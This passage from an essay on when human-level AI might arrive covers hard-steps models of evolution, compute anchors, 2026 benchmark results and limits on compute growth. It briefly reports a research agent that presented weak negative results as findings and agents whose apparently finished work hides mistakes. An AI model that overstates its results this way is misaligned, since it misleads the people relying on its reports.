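| Octopus | Any between the wormlike ancestor and an animal that learns, remembers and uses tools | Luck in the ancestor's nervous system, or a hard step above the octopus's level |
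| Crow | Any in the past 300 million years on the way to making tools | Luck in the brain that crows and people both inherited, or a hard step above the crow's level |
| Elephant | Any in the past 100 million years on the way to roughly an ape's abilities | Luck in the brains of early mammals, or a hard step between ape and human |

The octopus provides evidence about the longest period of evolution separate from ours, but its brain may work so differently that no amount of further evolution would bring it to human level. Chess programs have a similar limitation, since they beat people with methods that are of little use for anything else. Crows and elephants are more closely related to us, so their brains are probably less different from ours, but they also share more of our ancestry and therefore more of any luck that helped human intelligence evolve.

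Such luck could be hard to spot. Eyes look easy to evolve because they evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the animals' common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some equally obscure feature of the wormlike ancestor may have made large brains possible later. They also note that nervous systems evolved only once, so there is no second case to show how easily they arise.

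No second species has reached human level either, but this is weak evidence for a hard step above the apes, because the first species to get there may stop others from following. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) calls this "pulling up the ladder" and mentions the unsettled question of whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction. It also argues that nearly every ability behind human technology exists to some degree in other animals.

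*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) takes more seriously the possibility that the evolution of human language was a hard step. Language lets people combine two expressions into a new one, then combine that with others, without limit. If this ability needed a specific set of mutations that were useless on their own, it could have been extraordinarily unlikely to evolve. Other scientists think language evolved gradually, as eyes did.

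### What the timing of the steps shows

The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out in 1983 that intelligence took a large part of Earth's habitable lifetime to evolve. The speed of evolution and the lifespan of the Sun have no obvious connection, so he expected evolution to need either far less time than the Sun allows or far more. If it needed far less, people should have appeared much earlier. If it needs far more, intelligence doesn't evolve in time on most planets, and on the few where it does, it tends to appear late, as it did on Earth. He concluded that intelligent life is rare.

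His model also gives an estimate of the number of hard steps. Suppose n of them have to happen in order, and their average waiting times β₁ to βₙ are all much longer than the habitable period L. The chance of completing them all by time t is then about tⁿ ÷ (n! × β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ). Only planets that finish within L have observers, so we divide this by the same expression with L in place of t:

share of civilisations that appear by time t = (t ÷ L)ⁿ

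The timing of steps in evolution can help to show how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. Shulman and Bostrom quote the economist Robin Hanson's example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. If we hear only about successful attempts, a lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years will both seem to have taken about a quarter of an hour.

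Earth has been habitable for roughly 4.4 billion years and may have 1.1 billion left, so we appeared about 80% of the way through its habitable period (t ÷ L = 0.8). With one hard step, 80% of civilisations would appear at least as early as ours did. With seven steps the share is 21%, with 12 it is 7%, and with 20 it is about 1%. Carter first proposed one or two steps, when scientists thought Earth had several billion years left, and later raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Shulman's range is zero to seven. Our arrival time practically rules out hundreds of hard steps, so luck can't have sped up the evolution of intelligence continuously over billions of years.

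The model also limits how many hard steps can be recent. If the last of seven was recent, the other six should be scattered randomly over the previous 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them falls within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is under 1%. The timing therefore fits one hard step between ape and human, but not two or more.

Early luck is also consistent with the evidence, and the timing of evolution may not reveal it. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but nearly all are of a kind that can't develop into a human-level brain, and the first kind to appear prevents others from evolving. On the few lucky planets, the right kind would have appeared just as quickly. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* describes a similar effect, in which a hard step has to happen early, before a faster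 change leads to a dead end.

It is less clear that there were any hard steps at all. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues studied the origins of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence, and concluded that the expected waits probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. But they assumed at the start that every order of magnitude for each wait was equally likely, from a few minutes up to immense periods. The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, because the waiting times cancel out of the calculation and the fossil dates therefore can't rule out even the longest ones. They acknowledge that much more conservative assumptions would reverse the result.

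Mills and colleagues offer an alternative with no hard steps. In their account, intelligence came late because Earth's surface wasn't suitable for complex life until changes such as the rise of oxygen, which happened over geological time. This would explain Carter's coincidence without extraordinary luck.

Mills and colleagues also question one of the main tests for a hard step. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* requires candidates to have happened only once, since something so unlikely would be very unlikely to happen twice. They reply that other occurrences may have left no surviving descendants. For example, biologists long thought that complex cells had only once gained the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing bacteria, until they recognised that a small group of amoebae had done it separately. If those few species had died out a billion years ago, probably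 nobody would know.

Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved Carter's model. They compared eight published lists of hard steps. All eight included the origin of *Homo sapiens*, and none listed nervous systems as a separate step.

### Kosoy's easy and hard modules

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, places a hard step close to the origin of humans. In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, she conjectures that the time needed to find a program for general intelligence grows exponentially with the program's length. If so, evolution could have found such a program only through enormous luck. But luck can't explain a series of improvements between ape and human, because hard steps don't occur close together in time.

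She therefore divides intelligence into two modules. The easy one, E, can improve gradually through ordinary natural selection. The hard one, H, contains most of the complexity and cannot evolve gradually. An early version of E worked with a crude substitute for H that could handle only a narrow range of problems. Then H appeared by luck, perhaps in an ancestor resembling a chimpanzee. Natural selection quickly adapted E to use H, which produced modern humans.

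A rough calculation shows how small H could be. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived on Earth. If every one of them had been an independent attempt, 10⁴⁰ attempts would be enough to find one particular combination of about 133 bits. With that many attempts per planet, a combination of 183 bits would turn up on about 1 planet in 10¹⁵. Since 183 bits is only about 23 bytes, the small size of the genome is no evidence against a module of this kind. But if part of the combination is useful without the rest, natural selection can build it up gradually and the step isn't hard.

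If Kosoy is right, engineers can't find H by searching, but they could copy it from a brain and write a better E. The difficulty threshold would then depend heavily on how well people can read the brain's software.

Several commenters objected to the conjecture. A problem can take exponential time in the worst case and still have good approximate solutions that are easy to find. Kosoy agreed that human-level AI might be feasible even if her conjecture holds. Another commenter pointed out that computers already beat people at chess but couldn't recognise objects or move around as well as a chimpanzee, which would mean that evolution solved the difficult part of the problem before apes appeared. That objection is weaker now because computers recognise objects well.

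Kosoy later called her treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified" and said she was more confident that a hard step exists than that it came between chimpanzees and people. The model shows that a lucky step near the end is compatible with the fossil record, but nobody has identified anything in the brain that looks like H.

### Does a new algorithm have to repeat evolution?

The lifetime anchor is 10²⁴ FLOP and the evolution anchor is 10⁴¹, so counting all of evolution as training raises the estimate by 17 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI notes that there is no single obvious way to define the computation that "trained" the human brain. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky thinks the right comparison is somewhere between evolution and a human childhood.

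Cotra's estimate implies that evolution used more than 10³¹ FLOP to find each of the genome's 6.2 billion bits. But if the genome is like an AI's training code, evolution's search corresponds mainly to the work of discovering a learning algorithm. A researcher who finds a good one by thinking and experimenting doesn't have to repeat that search. A new training run could then start from random settings, as Byrnes imagines in *Sharp left turn discourse*.

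The comparison with evolution is more appropriate if developers can't write a fast learner themselves and hope that one will emerge during training. Evolution produced the human brain in roughly this way, and the brain learns much faster than evolution does. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this history doesn't show AI training will go the same way. If he is right, the amount of computation evolution used is also a poor guide to how much training will need.

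Even with the right algorithm, a developer might have to find substitutes for the expectations and training signals that babies are born with. Developers can write some of these by hand, and a model can learn others from recordings of the world, which should take far less computation than evolving them. But if training couldn't find Kosoy's hard module either, a developer would have to copy it from a brain, however much computation was available.

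## What systems built with large computing budgets show

AI companies have trained LLMs with rapidly growing amounts of computation, and the results are evidence about the difficulty threshold for human-level AI.

A success is more informative about the threshold than a failure. If a model trained with 5×10²⁶ FLOP can prove new theorems, then that much computation is enough, given the ideas and data its developers had. The minimum could be far lower. If the model fails, that shows only that one algorithm, trained on one dataset and run in one way, wasn't good enough. A different algorithm might succeed with a thousandth of the computation.

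A model's score can depend on the software used to test it. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official test software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Its training hadn't changed, so the 7.8% was a poor guide to what that much training can achieve.

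### How large the training runs are

As of July 2026, the largest training run with a public compute estimate was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is 25 times the estimate for GPT-4 (2×10²⁵ FLOP) and 500 times the lifetime anchor.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Developers have increased computation by using more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018. Because runs can't keep getting longer, Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 unless developers compensate with more chips.

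A newer model doesn't always have a larger training run. Earlier GPT models grew about a hundredfold with each release, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. GPT-5 probably used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI got better returns from post-training (the reinforcement learning and other training that follows text prediction) but couldn't expand it fast enough to match GPT-4.5's total. OpenAI's projected spending on computation for research and development still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

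There is no comparable public figure for the leading closed models of 2026, whose parameters are private. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company trained on more than 100,000 chips. Running for 90 days at 40% of their maximum speed, 100,000 chips as fast as the B200 would do about 6×10²⁶ FLOP, close to Grok 4's total. But OpenAI hasn't said how long the run took, and a longer run or lower-precision arithmetic could raise the figure severalfold.

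Much larger runs are already possible. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% of that capacity, it could do about 5×10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days.

### What the models could do in 2026

METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it, then runs the model on it six times and fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

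chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as before. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon describes how difficult the task is, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

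On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance on each one.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The horizon has since grown faster. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

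By then METR was running out of hard tasks. It needs tasks that a model fails to locate that model's horizon, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks. Still, the pace of progress surprised people who follow the subject closely. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative.

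In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added tasks that would take people far longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. In February *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing spending. If the reported figure is right, the slowdown hadn't begun by November.

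Progress in mathematics was even faster. FrontierMath is a set of problems that take experts hours or days. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score had risen from about 10% to about 25% that year. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the set.

ARC-AGI-3 is the more interesting test for the difficulty threshold because it measures learning. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, how the game behaves and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra.

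The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and Astra had to decide what to keep in its notes. Its scores with this harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With it, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning turned off. So how Astra kept track of earlier work affected its scores more than how much it reasoned at each step.

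The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing companies, but the 99.9% figure is the right one for setting an upper limit on the difficulty threshold, because any success counts there, however the developer achieved it.

Astra also learned from little experience. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra, running in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here. But some of the games are public, so developers can train models on similar ones. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached human level. The games also have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most human work.

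Another test removes the written reasoning that models usually produce before they answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon without this reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028.

### Where the models still fall short

METR has listed several ways in which its original tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses them to criticise the measure. A program can score every task. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely penalise mistakes. METR adds that its task times are for a capable person new to the project, and that someone who already knew it might be much faster.

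Naam found earlier that models complete much shorter tasks in OpenAI's own research than on coding benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he updates the comparison and adds data from Google. The Mythos row below uses his reading of METR's chart.

| Tasks | Model | Success rate | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
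| METR's suite | Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | 4 hours |
| Research work at OpenAI | Models in use there | 80% | 16 minutes |
| Research work at Google | Models in use there | 80% | 9 minutes |

Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are still 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Part of the gap comes from different ways of timing people. An expert who knows a project may be up to ten times as fast as METR's newcomers, and correcting for a tenfold difference would leave the estimates three or four times too high.

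The models are also getting better at research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, the success rate of its agents (models that act on their own through a series of steps) rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

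AI models seem particularly weak at judgement. METR's November update included tasks with no automatic score, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

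Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent on something closer to a whole research project. They gave it the central questions of two unpublished papers, so it couldn't look up the answers. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, more money for experiments and full internet access. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

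The agent did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Its early ideas were much like the human authors' ideas, but it tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. In both runs it dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach after that. It also asked other AI tools to review its drafts. Its own reviewer never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with hours left and less than half the model budget spent.

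Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in their own setup probably didn't cause them. But two papers are a tiny sample, the graders knew an AI had written the work, and neither model was the best available by the end of the year.

METR has also compared how much it costs agents and people to make the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contributors need about $2,500 of work for each 1% gain in speed. It tested six AI models with budgets of up to $10,000 per run. At best, they were better value than people only on budgets below $3,300. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older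 models were noise. The $2,500 estimate is very uncertain, and the models started from a record that people had already improved many times.

### How quickly a capability becomes cheap

The first system to do something usually does it inefficiently, so its cost is a loose upper limit on what the task has to cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected the prices of running models on benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 to $40 in two years.

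Only part of this fall lowers the difficulty threshold, because cheaper chips and stronger competition reduce prices without reducing the computation needed. After removing those effects, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms account for about 3× a year, close to the historical estimate for text prediction. These figures measure the cost of running models, so they are weak evidence of how fast training gets cheaper.

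People disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper because the price of a fixed level of performance has been falling, while the price of running the newest models has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The newest models cost more to run because they are larger and reason for longer. By October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices.

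A system can cost more per step but less per task. In the Standard harness, Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000 with the most reasoning and $50,000 with none, and the run with the most reasoning scored nearly twice as high. People still cost far less on this test. ARC Prize paid them roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Other developers also catch up quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity tasks, was six to seven months behind the best closed models at those tasks. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.) The lag may be different for other skills, and distillation may account for some of the catching up.

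### Is scale enough?

Some people conclude that scaling up current methods will be enough to build human-level AI. Epoch AI describes past AI progress as "dominated by scale". It is tempting to expect the same in the future, because abilities that critics thought were missing, such as exploring an unfamiliar game efficiently, have kept appearing as computing budgets grew.

METR's judgement tasks are hard to fit into this view. Models that can finish a week of programming didn't produce a single test that METR's staff wanted to use. More computation might fix that, but models have improved most on tasks where a program can check the answer, and nobody knows how to provide a similar training signal for judgement. Nor does computation explain all the recent progress. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR ruled out extra computing power as the source of the recent acceleration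 at Anthropic. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think greater spending and other inputs explain much of it.

Others think human-level AI needs both larger budgets and new ideas. They can point to reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Bengio and colleagues noted that these models brought large gains mostly without larger training runs, and took this as a sign that further clever techniques remain to be found. On Epoch's capability index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

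Developers have since achieved a lot without any publicly known idea of similar importance, which counts against this view. The best models went from under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 to 99.9% within months. Part of the rise came from preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its history, which is useful engineering but not a new theory of learning. However, OpenAI could have made a discovery and kept it secret. The view is also hard to refute, because its supporters can call almost any improvement a new idea.

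Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and Byrnes expect the approach to stall below human level. The failures in open-ended research fit Byrnes's view that LLMs are mainly imitators. No model has come close to passing his test, which is to build a billion-dollar company without human help.

But mathematical results reported in 2026 challenge Byrnes's view. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. In November, Zvi's blog post *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which Byrnes had used as an example of a problem nobody could solve. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It isn't clear how much of the thinking was Alpoge's. If the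 result holds up, LLMs can go beyond existing human knowledge, at least in a field where a program can check the work.

Byrnes can reply that most human work has no such checker. That reply works less well against Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, because the model had to discover the rules and goals while it played. Kirgis and colleagues plan a larger version of their experiment, with more papers and newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which would be a better test than either result. If those models still abandon their best ideas within hours and can't recover from a bad research plan, the case for a missing ingredient will be stronger. If they start to produce papers that the original authors would accept, Byrnes will have to explain how imitation got them that far.

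## When hardware is the limit and when software is

If today's models fall short because they need more computation, faster chips and larger data centres will eventually supply it. If they fall short because researchers are missing an idea, extra hardware may do little good until somebody comes up with that idea.

### The argument from cheap hardware

For decades some researchers expected human-level AI to follow soon after computers became as powerful as the brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs improve about as fast as AI researchers get faster machines. He attributed AI's slow progress to researchers not using the better computers that had been developed. Between 1960 and 1990 computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but tight budgets kept most AI programs at about a million instructions per second. After 1990 the power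 available to them doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech and drive cars across the country. Chess programs had improved all along, because computer companies lent their best machines to run them.

Moravec forecast that home computers would reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second, his figure for the brain, before 2030. His hardware forecast was about right, but no human-level program accompanied it. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge relied on the same trend in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

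Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, gave ideas a larger role. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he guessed that a machine with the brain's computing power would cost about $10 million, and that the price would halve every four years. But he called a general theory of problem solving the "most critical bottleneck" and thought developing one could take from 1 to 50 years. After that, he expected human-level problem solving in several fields within about another decade.

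The obvious objection is that a fast computer still needs the right software. According to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his adviser John McCarthy thought in the 1970s that existing computers were already good enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's evidence in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that Moravec's examples came from fields such as chess and speech recognition, which many researchers had avoided because they thought computing speed was the limit. Those researchers had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Hanson also asked whether Moravec's logic meant firing most AI researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest.

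Moravec answered with a simple model. A thousand researchers start with computers that do 100 million instructions per second, and the speed they can afford doubles each year. They reach 10¹⁴ instructions per second in year 20. Ten researchers with a hundred times as much computing power each would get there in year 14, if they could make the necessary discoveries by then. Moravec doubted that they could, because discoveries depend partly on luck and ten people don't get many chances, so even in his model progress depends on ideas as well as hardware.

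### Why a late arrival might be sudden

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, set out the hardware argument in two steps: computers more powerful than the brain will become cheap within several decades, and people will then probably write the software within another two decades. Together, these steps imply human-level AI before 2060.

Sandberg summarised their reply in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). He noted that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without a comparable improvement in AI. He suspected that AI depends on a series of rare insights and slow experiments, which extra researchers can't speed up much. He wrote that ten thousand people working for one year probably couldn't beat a thousand working for ten.

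They then asked how much spare hardware would exist when the first human-level AI arrived. If hardware is the limit, the first system will need about as much computing power as any project can afford, so its builders can't run many copies until they get more machines. Solomonoff imagined something similar, and thought it would take about ten years to build the ten thousand copies needed to match all the world's computer scientists.

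If ideas are the limit, computers will become powerful enough for human-level AI before researchers find the algorithm, and will keep improving during the search. This produces a hardware overhang, as in chess before Deep Blue. According to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, if developers used the spare hardware for AI, there would probably be many powerful AI systems as soon as there was one. Salamon (2011) noted that developers might also run some of the copies far faster than the speed of human thought. Because more hardware is available the longer the search takes, Shulman and Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would arrive fairly gradually if it came early, but suddenly if it came late.

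The overhang could already be large. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If a human-level AI needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about what one H100 can do, those chips could run roughly 20 million copies. If it also needs a byte of memory for every synapse in a human brain, each copy would need about 1,250 H100s, and the chips could run only about 16,000 copies.

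Their conclusion assumes, among other things, that the new algorithm works well almost as soon as someone finds it. If weak versions come first, as Paul Christiano expects of valuable technologies, people will have years to notice them and expand their use. The conclusion also assumes that a late arrival means the ideas came late. But human-level AI could be late because it needs an enormous amount of computation, in which case no unused hardware would pile up. Human-level AI could therefore arrive late and gradually, although Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for this.

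Their account of an early arrival also needs correcting. Eth and Davidson noted that the chips used to train a system can afterwards run many copies of it. Chips that completed a training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days could run about 64,000 copies, each needing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. So even if hardware is the limit, there could be many copies from the start.

### A model with both limits

A simple model shows how the two limits combine. Suppose the largest training run is 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, and grows fivefold a year. Suppose also that human-level AI would need R FLOP with today's methods, and that better algorithms cut this to a third each year. After t years,

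available computation = 5×10²⁶ × 5^t

required computation = R ÷ 3^t

The gap between them shrinks 15-fold a year, so the two are equal when

t = ln(R ÷ 5×10²⁶) ÷ ln 15

Each extra order of magnitude in R adds only about ten months to the wait for enough computation. If available computation stops growing and only algorithms improve, each extra order of magnitude adds 2.1 years. The table shows the wait in years. Its middle column uses Cotra's medium-horizon estimate, adjusted for six years of algorithmic progress.

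| Yearly growth in available computation | R = 10³⁰ | R = 4×10³¹ | R = 10³⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| 2.5× | 3.8 | 5.6 | 10.6 |
| 1.3× (flat spending, better chips) | 5.6 | 8.3 | 15.7 |
| None | 6.9 | 10.3 | 19.5 |

The exact starting point matters little. Colossus 2 could probably do a run ten times as large as Grok 4's, but starting from there would take only ten months off the figures in the first row. The bottom row is probably too optimistic, because researchers would find better algorithms more slowly if they stopped getting more chips for their experiments.

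If R is 10²⁴ FLOP and nobody knows the algorithm, software is the only limit. Assuming training compute grew fivefold a year, the largest runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP nearly four years before Grok 4. If the chance of discovering the algorithm is 2% a year, there is an even chance that it takes more than 34 years, however fast chips improve.

More generally, human-level AI requires both enough computation and a working algorithm, so it can't arrive before the later of the two. If the algorithm comes later, the overhang grows during the delay. Suppose the largest training run grows 2.5-fold a year for ten years, and someone then finds an algorithm that needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train a human-level system. The largest run would by then use enough computation to train that system nearly five million times.

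### Can computation keep growing fivefold a year?

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year for past growth in training compute. At those rates, the wait for a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP would be 7.4 to 8.6 years. The exact rate matters less than whether such growth can last that long.

The next table shows what the decisive training run would take if it did. The figures are for a 90-day run at 40% of the chips' top speed, assuming an H100 costs $3 an hour today. Each year a dollar buys 30% more computation, and chips become 40% more energy-efficient, the rate in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

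| | R = 10³⁰ | R = 10³⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Years until there is enough computation | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| Size of the training run by then | 5×10²⁸ FLOP | 1.7×10³² FLOP |
| Cost of the run | $46 billion | $44 trillion |
| Power needed | 9 gigawatts | 5,700 gigawatts |

The smaller run is expensive but imaginable. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, though that covers all its activities. The larger run would cost about 40% of what the world economy now produces in a year and use more electricity than the world generates. Fivefold growth could continue for eight years only if the economy changed radically.

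Chip production is already growing more slowly than that. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Leading developers can grow faster than the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips, measured by computing power, at the end of 2025. But if the top two companies start with 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold a year, they will have about 80% within five years and can then hardly grow faster than the total.

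Finding enough electricity in one place is also difficult. The computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is only about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. A 90-day training run there could use about 1.2×10²⁸ FLOP, less than half of what fivefold annual growth in training compute from Grok 4 would require by then. Developers could make up the difference by training for longer, using lower-precision arithmetic or splitting a run across several sites. Epoch AI has described how a 10-gigawatt run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, but it expects companies to build bigger sites first.

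Large sites also take years to build, though companies have been speeding up. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* had not expected Hyperion until late 2029 or 2030.

Money may be the hardest limit to get around. Investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers use most of the chips, fourfold growth would require this spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that, in June 2026, five large technology companies were on course for their capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. A later study of Anthropic in the same collection found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Even if spending stops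 rising, companies can keep adding chips, and the chips will keep improving.

These limits hardly affect the lower requirement. In 2024 *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would be about eight times that size by mid-2030. But in those five years better algorithms would reduce a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP to 4×10²⁷, well within reach. With the same improvement, a requirement of 10³⁶ would still be some 20,000 times too large for the feasible run. If compute grew fivefold a year for three years and spending on the largest run then levelled off, that requirement would take about 13 years to meet.

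### Who could build it, and would anyone notice?

If human-level AI needs a $46 billion training run, only a few companies and governments could build the first one, and most of the companies would be American. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

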